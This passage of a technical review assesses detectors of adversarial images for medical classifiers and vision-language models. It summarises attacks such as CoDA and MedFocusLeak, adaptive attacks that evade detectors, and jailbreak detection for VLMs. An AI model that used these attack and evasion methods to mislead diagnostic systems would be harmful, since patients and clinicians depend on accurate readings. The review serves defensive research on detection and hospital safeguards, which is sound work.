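Some of the evidence that scanner differences affect detectors comes from *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection. In one test on microscope images, a detector that combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers almost perfectly picked out cells from another species, imaged with a different scanner at a different institution. It did much worse on a new cell type from the same species, scanner and institution. The change of species may explain part of the gap, but the result suggests that the score depends strongly on equipment.

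According to *MaRS* (2026), out-of-distribution medical images deviate mostly in directions along which the reference images hardly vary, as attacked photographs did in Li and Li's test. Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to these directions, which helps it detect attacks but can also make it flag images from an unfamiliar scanner.

Implants pose a similar problem. *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) trained models on chest X-rays without support devices and tested whether the distance could detect X-rays with pacemakers. An attack detector that flagged those X-rays would be raising a false alarm.

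Even curated collections contain unexpected images. *Outlier Detection in Large Radiological Datasets using UMAP* (2024) reports 92 side-view X-rays in a public collection that should contain only frontal ones, and block artefacts, noise and poor alignment in another collection. Some small clusters of outliers came almost entirely from one patient, and a detector might flag such a patient at every follow-up visit.

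### CoDA, an attack made from ordinary processing

The boundary between attack and variation almost disappears in CoDA, the attack that Chen and colleagues built from routine processing steps. It can chain up to three stages:

1. **Acquisition.** A smooth pattern brightens or darkens parts of the image, imitating uneven exposure.
2. **Display.** The software changes the window and level, the tone curve and the number of grey levels.
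3. **Delivery.** It shrinks and re-enlarges the image, then compresses it.

For a pixel value x between 0 and 1, the window step computes (x − c)/w + ½, where c is the window's centre and w its width, and clips the result to between 0 and 1. With c = 0.5 and w = 0.5, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.7, while 0.8 becomes 1.1 and is clipped to 1. Clipping can remove detail in the brightest areas.

CoDA searches the settings of all seven combinations of stages and keeps the result that most favours the wrong answer. To keep the image plausible, it requires a structural similarity score of at least 0.9 or 0.8 for the whole image and also for the anatomy alone. This score compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical images. If a candidate scores too low, CoDA blends it with the original until it passes.

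Chen and colleagues attacked four medical models of the CLIP type, using 100 images with disease and 100 without for each kind of scan. With the looser similarity limit and the stronger of two search methods, accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Brain MRI | Chest X-ray | Abdominal CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMed-CLIP | 81.5% → 44.0% | 64.0% → 24.5% | 57.5% → 22.0% |
| UniMed-CLIP | 65.0% → 44.0% | 58.5% → 42.5% | 54.0% → 8.5% |
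| BMC-CLIP | 78.5% → 57.0% | 50.5% → 32.5% | 54.0% → 40.0% |
| Rad-CLIP | 93.0% → 50.5% | 85.5% → 28.0% | 50.0% → 30.0% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so several of these models could barely do the task even on clean images. Rad-CLIP's X-ray results are more informative. Its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 33.5% even under the stricter similarity limit.

The researchers conclude that chaining stages does more damage than any single stage. Their comparison can't establish this, because CoDA chooses the most damaging of seven combinations, three of which are single stages. Among the single stages, display changes did the most damage, or tied for the most, for every model and kind of scan. On X-rays, they cut Rad-CLIP's accuracy to 40.0%.

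Radiologists often change display settings, so a detector that flags CoDA images will probably also flag clean images with similar settings. If it accepts those settings, it will miss the attack. The study didn't test any of the detectors described earlier. It also searched for the worst settings, so it doesn't show that ordinary processing does this much harm. A hospital could avoid part of the problem by having its own software apply a fixed window to the archived file before the model reads it.

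Chen and colleagues also asked multimodal models to judge whether each image was a plausible product of clinical imaging. In a single response, the model gave a verdict with its confidence, cited one piece of technical evidence, considered a challenge to its verdict and made a final decision. Models from the GPT and Gemini families did fairly well on clean images but much worse on CoDA images, where they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. Two medical models, Lingshu and MedGemma, scored 0% on the CoDA images for all three kinds of scan, the same score a model would get by calling every image authentic. The task is somewhat unfair because CoDA is designed to produce plausible images.

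The proposed repair adds a small layer to the image encoder. If T is the encoder's features for the patches of an image, the layer outputs T + TWᵀ, and training adjusts only W. Training uses clean images and rewards answers that stay stable when the images are mildly processed. In the better version, training also makes the similarities between patches match those in a stronger model.

The repair raised accuracy on CoDA images for all three kinds of scan, but accuracy remained clearly lower than on clean images, especially for X-rays and CT. The researchers tested the repaired model on saved attack images and didn't run CoDA again on the model itself. An attacker who did so might undo much of the improvement.

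### Patients with rare anatomy

No processing standard can remove variation among patients. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 vision-language models on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matched images of typical anatomy, using simple questions such as how many kidneys or fingers an image showed.

The models' mean accuracy fell from 71% on typical anatomy to 28% on rare anatomy. GPT-5, the most accurate model on the rare images, fell from 79.9% to 43.9%, while the average for three medical students fell from 91.2% to 83.0%. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 96% of the time. Stronger models released since then may do better.

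A model is more likely to misread images of unusual patients, so flagging these images could be useful even when there is no attack. But about 1 person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, so a detector that flagged every case would raise about 200 false alarms in 100,000 abdominal scans of different people, from this one harmless variant alone.

A detector might not flag patients with rare anatomy. Mayer and colleagues found that an image encoder's features differed less between typical and rare anatomy than between body regions. However, they averaged the features over each image, which may have hidden local differences.

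Asking a VLM whether an image looks odd does not solve the problem either, because the models labeled most images atypical, including most of the typical ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but when it labeled a rare image atypical, it identified the relevant abnormality only 34.1% of the time. Some "typical" images may have contained other abnormalities, so some of the alarms on them may have been correct.

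### Why false alarms outnumber attacks

If attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of images that are attacked, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a hospital processes 100,000 images, 10 of which have been attacked, and its detector matches the average rates reported for the radiology noise test, catching 94.8% of attacked images and wrongly flagging 3.0% of clean ones. On average, it would flag about 9.5 attacked images and 3,000 clean ones, so only about one flagged image in 317 would have been attacked.

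For half the alarms to be real, the number of false alarms must equal the number of true ones:

f = tπ / (1 − π) = 0.948 × 10 / 99,990 ≈ 0.0095%

That is one false alarm per 10,500 clean images, a rate more than 300 times lower than 3.0%:

| False-positive rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0% | 3,000 | 9.5 | 0.3% |
| 1.0% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
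| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |

The table is optimistic because a stricter threshold also catches fewer attacks. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. It caught 95.4% of FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs at a 10% false-positive rate, but only 57.7% at 1%.

Alarms are more likely to be real where attacks are more common. If 1% of the images that clinics send to an insurer were fraudulent, the same noise test would raise 948 true alarms and 2,970 false ones per 100,000 images, so about a quarter of the alarms would be real.

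Testing images in batches doesn't help with very rare attacks. *USAD* (2026) compares a batch of images with a set of known clean ones. When 10% of the images were attacked, it flagged 65.0% of batches of 50 and 96.1% of batches of 1,000. When 1% were attacked, it flagged only 6.7% of batches of 1,000, barely more than its 5% false-alarm rate. If the share of attacked images halves, the test needs roughly four times as many images to be equally reliable. Even a correct alarm doesn't identify which images in the batch were attacked.

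### What the AUC hides

Two detectors can have the same AUC and perform very differently in use. For example, detector A might score 99% of attacked images above every clean image and the other 1% below every clean image. Detector B might score 99% of clean images below every attacked image and the other 1% above every attacked image. Both have an AUC of 99%.

At a false-positive rate of 0.0095%, detector A catches 99% of attacks and detector B catches none. In the hospital example, B would raise about 1,000 false alarms before its first correct one. Either detector could have an AUC above 98%, like those Ma and colleagues reported for deep-feature detectors.

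Most medical test sets are also too small to measure such low rates. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested on 624 chest X-rays, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.16%. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.0095% would take about 31,600 clean images without a false alarm.

### Setting and updating thresholds

A hospital can choose a threshold from the scores of its own clean images. If it has n such images and wants a false-positive rate of at most α, it sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the score in position

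k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

With 99 clean calibration images and a target false-positive rate (α) of 5%, the detector flags any image that scores above the 95th-lowest calibration score. The expected false-positive rate is at most 5%, provided that new images come from the same mix as the calibration images. At α = 0.0095%, the method needs at least 10,500 clean images, because a smaller set has no score high enough to serve as the threshold.

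A detector's false-positive rate can rise sharply when the mix of images changes. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* tests a detector of AI-generated X-rays whose threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The detector flagged 4.8% of new NIH images, but 59.4% of genuine X-rays from another public collection, Open-I.

*A Few Large Shifts* tests a detector of adversarial images in a similar way. The researchers set a 5% threshold on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, applied harmless changes, and then set a new threshold for each change:

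| Harmless change | False-positive rate, original threshold | False-positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |

This is good evidence that recalibration controls false alarms. It doesn't show that the detector remains useful, because the researchers give no detection rates at the new thresholds. The threshold for pixelated images must be much higher, and many attacks might fall below it.

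*From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* distinguishes threshold drift from ranking loss. In threshold drift, all the scores move but fakes still score higher than genuine images, so a new threshold fixes the problem. In ranking loss, the scores of the two groups overlap more, and no threshold can separate them as well as before. JPEG compression caused ranking loss, reducing the detector's AUC from 98.7% to 84.1%.

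Diagnostic models have similar trouble when they are moved between hospitals. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that they usually still found disease but wrongly diagnosed more healthy patients. One model instead found only 0.1% of the disease cases in another collection. An attack detector moved to a new site could likewise raise too many false alarms or almost no alarms at all.

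These results support setting a separate threshold for each site, scanner and kind of scan, but this requires more data. A hospital with 12 combinations of scanner and protocol would need about 126,000 clean images in total to set each threshold at 0.0095%, and some examinations are too rare to ever supply enough. Pooling similar scans would reduce the data needed but could hide differences between them.

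The hospital should also recheck its thresholds after updates to the scanner or processing software, not only after updates to the diagnostic model. An attacker can exploit the update itself. Xu and Li warn that contaminated reference images can gradually shift what a detector treats as normal, so the calibration images should come from verified files.

### Whether combined checks solve the problem

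Combining detectors can reduce false alarms if their errors are independent. Suppose two such detectors each have the noise test's rates, and the hospital acts only when both flag an image. The false-positive rate falls to 0.03², or 0.09%, and the true-positive rate to 0.948², or 89.9%. False alarms drop from 3,000 to 90, and the system still catches about 9 of the 10 attacks. Requiring a third such detector to flag the image too would leave about 3 false alarms.

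Combining detectors prevents fewer false alarms when the same clean images trigger several of them. A pacemaker, for example, could trigger detectors based on Mahalanobis distance, frequency spectrum and edge maps at once. If the same 1% of 100,000 clean images triggered every detector, the hospital would still get about 1,000 false alarms, however many detectors it added. An image detector is therefore best combined with a test whose errors have unrelated causes, such as a check of the file's digital signature, but few scanners sign their files.

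Some detectors tolerate certain harmless changes. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 96.4% accuracy on everyday photographs with ordinary random noise. The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* kept its false-positive rate close to 5% when the noise was faint, but the rate rose to 17.5% for noise of 32/255.

USAD provides stronger evidence. It initially flagged 8% to 10% of clean batches from a newer collection of similar photographs. When the researchers raised the threshold so that it flagged only 1% of these batches, it still caught more than 99% of attacked batches. However, every image in the attacked batches had been perturbed with a budget of 4/255, so the test was much easier than finding one faint attack among thousands of scans.

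Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest using the diagnostic model only when it is confident. In one test on chest X-rays, this raised the detection rate from 86.1% to 98.0% and lowered the false-positive rate from 3.0% to 1.8%. But the researchers selected images whose predictions were close to the correct diagnosis, and a hospital wouldn't yet know the correct diagnosis. The restriction also excluded 195 of the 624 images, and a rate of 1.8% would still mean about 1,800 false alarms in the hospital example.

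### What a flag should trigger

The right response to a flagged image depends on how much work a false alarm creates. If a radiologist reads every scan, the system can withhold the model's answer for flagged images. Each flag creates extra work when the model works alone. At two minutes per image, reviewing 3,000 false alarms would take 100 hours. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) notes that too many false alarms make a system for tissue slides impractical for pathologists, but that reviewing them can still take less work than examining every slide.

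Xu and Li recommend a graded response, with cheap checks first and costly action only when several kinds of evidence agree. In a hospital, this could work as follows:

1. **Review.** The system withholds the model's answer, and a radiologist reads the image. Software fetches the original file again and repeats the processing, which may reveal a bad export or a change made after archiving.
2. **Rescan.** Staff take a new image if the first is unreadable or its origin remains in doubt. This is easy for a skin photograph, but another CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation.
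3. **Refusal.** The hospital or insurer rejects the file only if there is separate evidence of tampering, such as a failed signature check or a suspicious entry in the audit log.

When an image gets a high detector score, a rescan can help to identify the cause. Motion blur may disappear, while an implant or a rare organ shape will appear again. A normal second score doesn't prove that someone attacked the first image, and an attacker who is still active could cause a second high score. Refusing images on the score alone would penalise patients with implants or unusual anatomy, whose scans may keep scoring high.

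Some systems already route unusual cases differently, which doesn't require a score that can identify an attack. *AT-CXR* (2025), for example, describes a chest X-ray triage system that uses Mahalanobis distance and the classifier's confidence to decide how to handle each case. *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020) supports this approach because its adversarial score also distinguished ordinary corruptions that harmed a classifier's predictions from those that didn't. "Unreliable input" would therefore be a more accurate label than "attack" for most alarms.

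Attackers can also exploit how a hospital responds to alarms. Xu and Li note that some attackers try to flood a system with alerts. Someone who submits many odd but harmless images could exhaust the reviewers or persuade the hospital to raise the detector's threshold, so staff should track alarms by sender as well as by image.

### Missing tests on hospital data

The medical studies of adversarial detectors described here used research collections, mostly public ones, rather than a continuous stream of hospital scans. The chest X-rays in the noise test all came from children, and the retinal photographs came from three cameras. CoDA used 200 public images for each kind of scan. The Open-I result does come from testing on a different collection, but the detector was for generated images.

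For a convincing hospital test, researchers would run a detector silently on every scan for several months, across several sites and at least one software update. They would keep the poorly exposed scans, scans showing implants and repeat examinations that researchers often remove, and report false alarms separately for each scanner and kind of scan. They could also add attacks to copies of the same scans to measure the detection rate at the thresholds the hospital would use.

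## Whether these detectors work in front of a vision-language model

Most of the medical evidence for detection comes from classifiers that choose between two, three or four diagnoses. A vision-language model answers in prose, and it isn't clear that the same detectors would protect it.

These detectors might work in front of a vision-language model because its language part receives an image only as features from the image encoder. An attack therefore has to change those features to change the answer, and their statistics might expose it regardless of what the language part does with them. A detector that examines only the pixels could be used unchanged.

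*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the main reason to doubt that these detectors work in front of a vision-language model. Training a model to match images with text can change which clean images lie close together in the encoder's features, and most feature detectors measure that closeness.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a feature, frequency or patch detector in front of a medical VLM. The available evidence comes from attacks on medical VLMs, from detectors tested on everyday photographs, and from detectors designed for other threats.

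### What changes when a model answers in prose

Kernel density and Mahalanobis distance detectors compare an image with clean images that have the diagnosis the model predicted. A VLM that writes "small pneumothorax on the left, heart size normal" doesn't predict a class, so there is no matching group of clean images. The defender can compare the image with all clean images instead, but the detector can then miss an attack.

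A single feature might average −3 in healthy X-rays and +3 in diseased ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. An attacked image with a value of 0 is then three standard deviations from both averages, so its squared Mahalanobis distance from each group is 9. If the defender merges the two groups and they are the same size, the average becomes 0 and the variance becomes 10, so the attacked image's distance drops to 0.

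Open-ended answers also make it harder to tell whether an attack worked. The radiology noise test compares one probability before and after adding noise. With a VLM, the defender has to compare two passages of text, which can mean the same thing even when they are worded differently, as with "no pneumothorax" and "both lungs fully expanded".

A clinician may also ask many questions about one image, and a perturbation that changes one answer may not change the others. In *SPARTA*, Hanif, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) designed an attack to work across differently worded questions. It succeeded 67% of the time on average across three medical VLMs and four sets of questions, compared with 62% for a baseline.

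Feature detectors have an advantage over detectors that compare answers. In most VLMs the encoder's features don't depend on the question, so a feature detector has to run only once per image, while a detector that compares answers has to run again for every question. The latter also has to allow for answers that change without an attack, because *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* reports that clinical VLMs can change their decisions when a prompt is reworded but keeps its meaning.

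Finally, many VLMs are closed, so the hospital can't fit a detector to the encoder without the manufacturer's help.

### Attacks on medical vision-language models

Early attacks on medical VLMs resembled attacks on classifiers. *Demonstration of an Adversarial Attack Against a Multimodal Vision Language Model* (Thota, Veerla and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on PLIP, a model that matches pathology images with text. In tests on 7,180 images of colon tissue, the attack always made PLIP give the wrong label the researchers had chosen. But PLIP was choosing among nine fixed tissue types, so the result is weak evidence about attacks on open-ended answers. The researchers also give the perturbation budget as 0.3 without stating the scale, so it is hard to judge how faint the changes were.

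*Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026, describes attacks on two sizes of MedGemma, Google's medical VLM, and on one general VLM. The attacks turned more than 40% of correct answers into wrong ones. The questions were again multiple-choice, and the images included radiology scans, pathology slides and heart tracings. The attacker needed the model's scores for possible next words but not its parameters, so a hospital could make this attack harder by not exposing those scores.

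The altered images resembled the results of ordinary preprocessing or file encoding, and the changes were mostly at low frequencies. A detector that looks for extra high-frequency energy would probably miss them, and a more sensitive one might also flag clean images. CoDA poses the same difficulty. The attacks worked better when they could change an image's colours than when they could change only its brightness, so greyscale scans may be somewhat harder to attack than pathology slides.

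Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *When Background Matters*, come closest to the way a clinician would use a VLM. Their attack, MedFocusLeak, leaves the diagnostic part of the image alone and changes only the background. They tested it on 1,000 images and six VLMs, none of whose parameters the attack used. A language model then judged how far each answer had shifted towards a wrong but plausible diagnosis. The last column of the table also takes into account how similar the altered image was to the original:

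| Model | Best of five earlier attacks | MedFocusLeak | MedFocusLeak, combined with image similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL 8B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| BioMedLlama-Vision | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| MedVLM-R1 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

These scores are ratings, so 0.48 doesn't mean that 48% of attacks succeeded. In a simpler test on 100 chest X-rays, where any wrong class counted as a success, the attack succeeded against BioMedLlama-Vision more than 90% of the time. OpenAI and Google have since replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with newer models, which may be easier or harder to mislead.

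### How detectable the background attack might be

MedFocusLeak used a perturbation budget of 16/255, sixteen times the 1/255 that was enough to defeat the early medical classifiers. Because energy grows with the square of the change, a fully altered pixel has 256 times as much. If the altered areas covered a fifth of the image, the total energy could be about 51 times that of a 1/255 change to every pixel. That should help a frequency detector, since the image-only detector that Lorenz and colleagues tested failed at 1/255 but caught nearly all attacks at 8/255, though with many false alarms.

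The location of the perturbation may also help detection. Many scans have a black surround, where a change of up to 16 grey levels should stand out on a map of local entropy. But the background in this attack can also include healthy tissue, which has plenty of natural texture that could hide the change.

These are only predictions, because Ghosh and colleagues tested none of the three types of detector. They tested ways of cleaning the image, including added noise, smoothing filters and JPEG compression. After cleaning, MedFocusLeak still scored about 0.51 on the Qwen model and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision. The researchers call this strong robustness because an earlier attack scored lower, but cleaning more than halved the BioMedLlama-Vision score, which was originally 0.68. If cleaning changes the model's answers that much, a detector that compares the answers before and after cleaning might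 work.

A hospital could also cover the background before the model reads the image. That could prevent this attack entirely, provided the software doesn't cover an unexpected finding.

An attacker who expected a detector would probably make fainter changes, which work less well. When Ghosh and colleagues reduced the perturbation budget to 4/255, the attack's score fell from 0.74 to 0.43 on the Qwen model and from 0.48 to 0.33 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A detector that catches only strong perturbations would therefore still have some value, because it would limit the attacker to weaker attacks.

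### How many clean images an encoder needs

Mahalanobis distance uses a covariance matrix with d(d + 1)/2 free entries for d features. The classifiers that Ma and colleagues attacked had 128 features in their last hidden layer, so the matrix would have 8,256 free entries. For an image encoder with 1,024 features, it would have 524,800.

The defender doesn't need 524,800 images, because each image supplies a value for every feature. But with 1,024 images or fewer, the matrix has no inverse and the distance can't be computed. With slightly more, the distance exists but is unreliable. If the features follow bell curves and the defender uses n clean reference images, the expected squared distance of a new clean image is

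d · (n + 1)(n − 1) / (n(n − d − 2))

With perfect knowledge of the covariance matrix and the average, it would simply be d. For 1,024 features, the formula gives:

| Clean reference images | Expected squared distance | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 15,222 | 14.9 times |
| 2,048 | 2,052 | 2.0 times |
| 5,120 | 1,281 | 1.25 times |
| 10,240 | 1,138 | 1.11 times |

A threshold set on separate clean images would correct for the larger distances, but it would not fix a more serious problem. A small reference set makes some directions look far less variable than they are. Mahalanobis distance gives those directions the most weight, so random errors can hide the signal of an attack.

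About ten thousand clean images for each kind of scan would therefore be a sensible target, on top of those needed to set the threshold.

A common way to manage with fewer is shrinkage, which blends the estimated matrix S with a simpler one:

S′ = (1 − λ)S + λvI

Here v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix, and λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, every direction gets the same weight and the method ranks images by straight-line distance. Heavy shrinkage makes the score more stable but removes the extra weight on low-variance directions that makes Mahalanobis distance useful against attacks.

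The defender can also compress the features first. In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, Hua, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced 4,096 features to 256 because covariance estimates and nearest-neighbour distances were unstable with few samples. This cut the number of free entries in the covariance matrix from about 8.4 million to 32,896.

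### Anomaly scores on image encoders

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues fitted four familiar scores to VLM encoders: kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance, and the average distance to the nearest clean images (k-NN). They found that VLM features are concentrated along fewer directions than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, and that attacks push images in directions along which clean images vary little.

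They also prove that attacked images lie farther, on average, from random clean images than other clean images do, but they assume that attacked images are more than three times as far from the region of clean images as any clean image can be. This assumes most of the conclusion, so the measurements matter more than the proof.

On five collections of everyday photographs, with a budget of 8/255, all four scores had AUCs of at least 96.6% with a version of CLIP. This is good evidence that feature statistics can work on an encoder trained with text. The team then tested the matching of images with captions, where there are no class labels, using only LID and k-NN. Two of the models, ALBEF and TCL, have an extra network that combines the image features with the text, and an attacker can aim at either set of features. On the Flickr30k photographs, the AUCs in per cent were:

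| Model | Score | Attack on image features | Attack on combined features | Adaptive attack on image features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | k-NN | 99.99 | – | 67.82 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | LID | 98.45 | – | 83.81 |
| CLIP, transformer version | k-NN | 100.00 | – | 61.16 |
| CLIP, transformer version | LID | 99.37 | – | 31.56 |
| ALBEF | k-NN | 99.75 | 54.84 | 51.38 |
| ALBEF | LID | 94.99 | 74.26 | 71.78 |
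| TCL | k-NN | 96.10 | 32.89 | 51.27 |
| TCL | LID | 90.88 | 84.72 | 77.15 |

The attack on combined features matters most for medical VLMs, because they also combine an image with a question. It reduced k-NN detection to close to chance on ALBEF, and on TCL it made attacked images look more typical to k-NN than clean ones. The attacker didn't need to know about the detector. LID detected the attack better, probably because it also used features from the network that combines image and text.

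The k-NN results on Flickr30k don't support Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that their method remains robust under adaptive attacks. On COCO, a larger collection, k-NN still fell to between 68% and 75%, while LID stayed between 83% and 94%.

Even those figures may be too high, because it seems the adaptive attacks could have been stronger, as with Medical Aegis. When an attack on ALBEF's combined features was adapted to LID, LID's AUC on Flickr30k rose from 74.26% to 89.83%. The adaptive tests used fewer reference images for ALBEF and TCL, which may explain part of the rise.

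*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* reports similar results for the same four scores on a CLIP encoder, under attacks that took each detector into account. The scores' average AUCs were between 64.8% and 75.2% on two sets of everyday photographs.

If the model is closed, the hospital could fit its detector to a public encoder instead, but encoders differ in what they respond to. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, mapped the fifth of each image that mattered most to different models. For the VLM LLaVA and two versions of CLIP, these regions had an intersection over union of only about 0.11. That is no better than chance, since two random fifths of an image would share 4% of it and together cover 36%, which also gives 0.11.

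The public encoder may still be useful against transferred attacks. An attacker who can't access the closed model has to compute the perturbation on a public one, and a detector fitted to a similar encoder might register it more strongly than the target does. This advantage disappears if the attacker queries the closed model directly.

### Detectors designed for vision-language models

Some newer detectors use the text that a VLM produces. *MirrorCheck*, from Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), in *MirrorCheck*, works in three steps:

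1. The VLM writes a caption for the image.
2. An image generator makes a new picture from the caption.
3. An image encoder compares the new picture with the original, and the detector raises an alarm if their features differ too much.

If an attack makes the VLM describe a dog as a lorry, the generator draws a lorry, which clearly doesn't match the original image. The method needs only the VLM's answer, so it works with closed models. A second version picks the generator and encoders at random and adds a little noise to the encoders' parameters to make adaptive attacks harder.

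Each test used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked photographs. The random version's accuracy ranged from 67% on MiniGPT-4 to 99% on BLIP-2. It usually beat the alternatives, but three of them reached 85% on MiniGPT-4, and one reached 87% on OpenFlamingo, compared with 81% for the random version. Its advantage was therefore weakest on some of the conversational models, which are the closest to a clinical assistant.

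Against an adaptive attack, accuracy exceeded 98% with seven or more encoders, but that test used only ten pairs of images. Even if a detector caught all ten attacks, its true detection rate could be as low as 74% at the 95% confidence level. The full process took about 15 seconds per image, although using fewer generation steps cut this to 1.2 seconds with some loss of accuracy.

This approach is harder to apply to medical images. MedFocusLeak keeps the type of scan correct and changes only the findings. If a VLM describes a brain MRI with a tumour as normal, the generator will draw a normal brain MRI. A general-purpose encoder may represent the two scans very similarly even though their diagnoses are opposite. The comparison would need an encoder that distinguishes diagnoses and a generator trained on medical images, and Fares and colleagues tested neither.

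*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector that measures how well an image matches a fixed list of general phrases in seven categories, without generating any images. The detector summarises the pattern of matches in 43 numbers, some of which measure how the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small network then uses these numbers to classify the image.

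The detector's AUC was above 91% in every test where it had trained on the same attack, and above 90% on unfamiliar attacks. Attacks designed to account for the detector lowered its AUC to between 76.9% and 86.0%. That is better than the results for the four feature scores, but far below the near-perfect results that first supported detection. A medical version would also need phrases that distinguish one finding from another.

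Another approach checks whether the image and the text support the same answer. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (ICML 2026), Yeon, Ha and colleagues compare a model's predictions from the text alone, the image alone and both together. They argue that the separate predictions for harmless inputs are compatible and settle when combined, and that an attack disrupts this. Their detector, FlowGuard, trains only on harmless inputs. It lowered the success rate of unfamiliar attacks from over 90% to under 15% and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 3%.

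Clinical text and images often disagree without any attack. For example, a doctor may ask whether a pneumothorax has grown when the new X-ray shows that it has gone. Agreement between text and image also proves little if a model's answer doesn't depend on the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) describes a test of nine VLMs on images from which researchers had removed only the lesion, with a matched edit elsewhere as a control. If a model still reports the erased lesion, its answer can't come from the visible evidence.

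The same finding weakens detectors that look for patches by covering a suspicious area and checking whether the answer changes. If a VLM gives the same answer with or without the relevant part of the image, an unchanged answer isn't evidence that the area is harmless.

### Telling unfamiliar images from attacks

Hua and colleagues tested whether JailDAM, an existing detector of jailbreaks, confuses unusual inputs with attacks. Jailbreaks are inputs that make a VLM ignore its safety rules, and JailDAM learns to detect them from harmless examples alone. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was 95% on familiar kinds of data. When the researchers added unfamiliar harmless data, including questions about radiology images, precision fell to 57%. The detector still caught about 95% of the attacks, so its main failing was false alarms.

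Their remedy, Representational Contrastive Scoring, uses two sets of examples. One version computes

score = distance to the nearest harmless group − distance to the nearest malicious group

Each distance is a Mahalanobis distance in the compressed features from a middle layer of the VLM. If the method were applied to adversarial images, a clean X-ray from a new scanner might lie 9 from the nearest clean group and 14 from the nearest attacked group, for a score of 9 − 14 = −5. An attacked X-ray at distances of 9 and 4 would score 9 − 4 = +5. A detector that measured only the distance to clean images would give both X-rays the same score.

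On LLaVA, this version had an average AUC of 98.6% and increased processing time per input by about 5.5%. But at the threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 15.2% of harmless inputs on LLaVA and 24.2% on a Qwen model, so a hospital would need a much stricter threshold.

The method also needs examples of attacks. It missed a new kind of multi-turn jailbreak until the researchers added five to ten examples of it. It could also miss an adversarial perturbation unlike any in the attacked set.

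Few of these detectors have faced medical images, and none of the tests described here measured how well they catch adversarial perturbations in them:

| Detector | Access it needs | Medical images in the test |
|---|---|---|
| GeoDetect | Encoder features, and combined features for some versions | None |
| MirrorCheck | The VLM's answer | None |
| Response profiles | Image and text encoders | None |
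| FlowGuard | The VLM's output probabilities | None mentioned in its abstract |
| Representational Contrastive Scoring | Inner layers of the VLM | Radiology questions, as harmless inputs in the test of JailDAM |

### Asking a vision-language model to judge authenticity

A hospital probably can't replace a separate detector by asking a VLM whether an image is genuine. The models that Chen and colleagues tested did badly on CoDA images, and a patient's record can affect a VLM's answer even when the image stays the same.

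Chiu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Text Over Image*, tested 17 VLMs on 1,200 authentic chest X-rays and skin images and an AI-edited version of each. The models first judged each image alone, then with a short record containing the patient's details and diagnosis. The researchers then added one line stating the image's source. Compared with the record without that line, the average effects were:

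| Source given in the record | Authentic images | AI-edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Little change in accuracy | Little change in accuracy overall, but 46–75% of correct verdicts reversed |
| AI-preprocessed | Smaller drop in accuracy | Smaller rise in accuracy |
| Edited by a named AI tool | Accuracy fell by 56–66 percentage points | Accuracy rose by 59–64 points |

With the basic record, the largest MedGemma model correctly accepted 97.6% of authentic X-rays from one collection. The model accepted none of them when the record named an AI editing tool. The higher accuracy on edited images doesn't mean that the models had become better at finding signs of editing, since the record already indicated that the images were edited.

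The test is partly unfair to the models, because the researchers asked for a verdict based on all the evidence, and a person who read that an AI tool had edited an image might reasonably call it fake. The hospital label is more worrying, because in insurance fraud the person who submits the altered image may also write the record, and would naturally name a hospital as the source. Many models were also poor at spotting edited images from the image alone, so there were few correct verdicts for a label to change.

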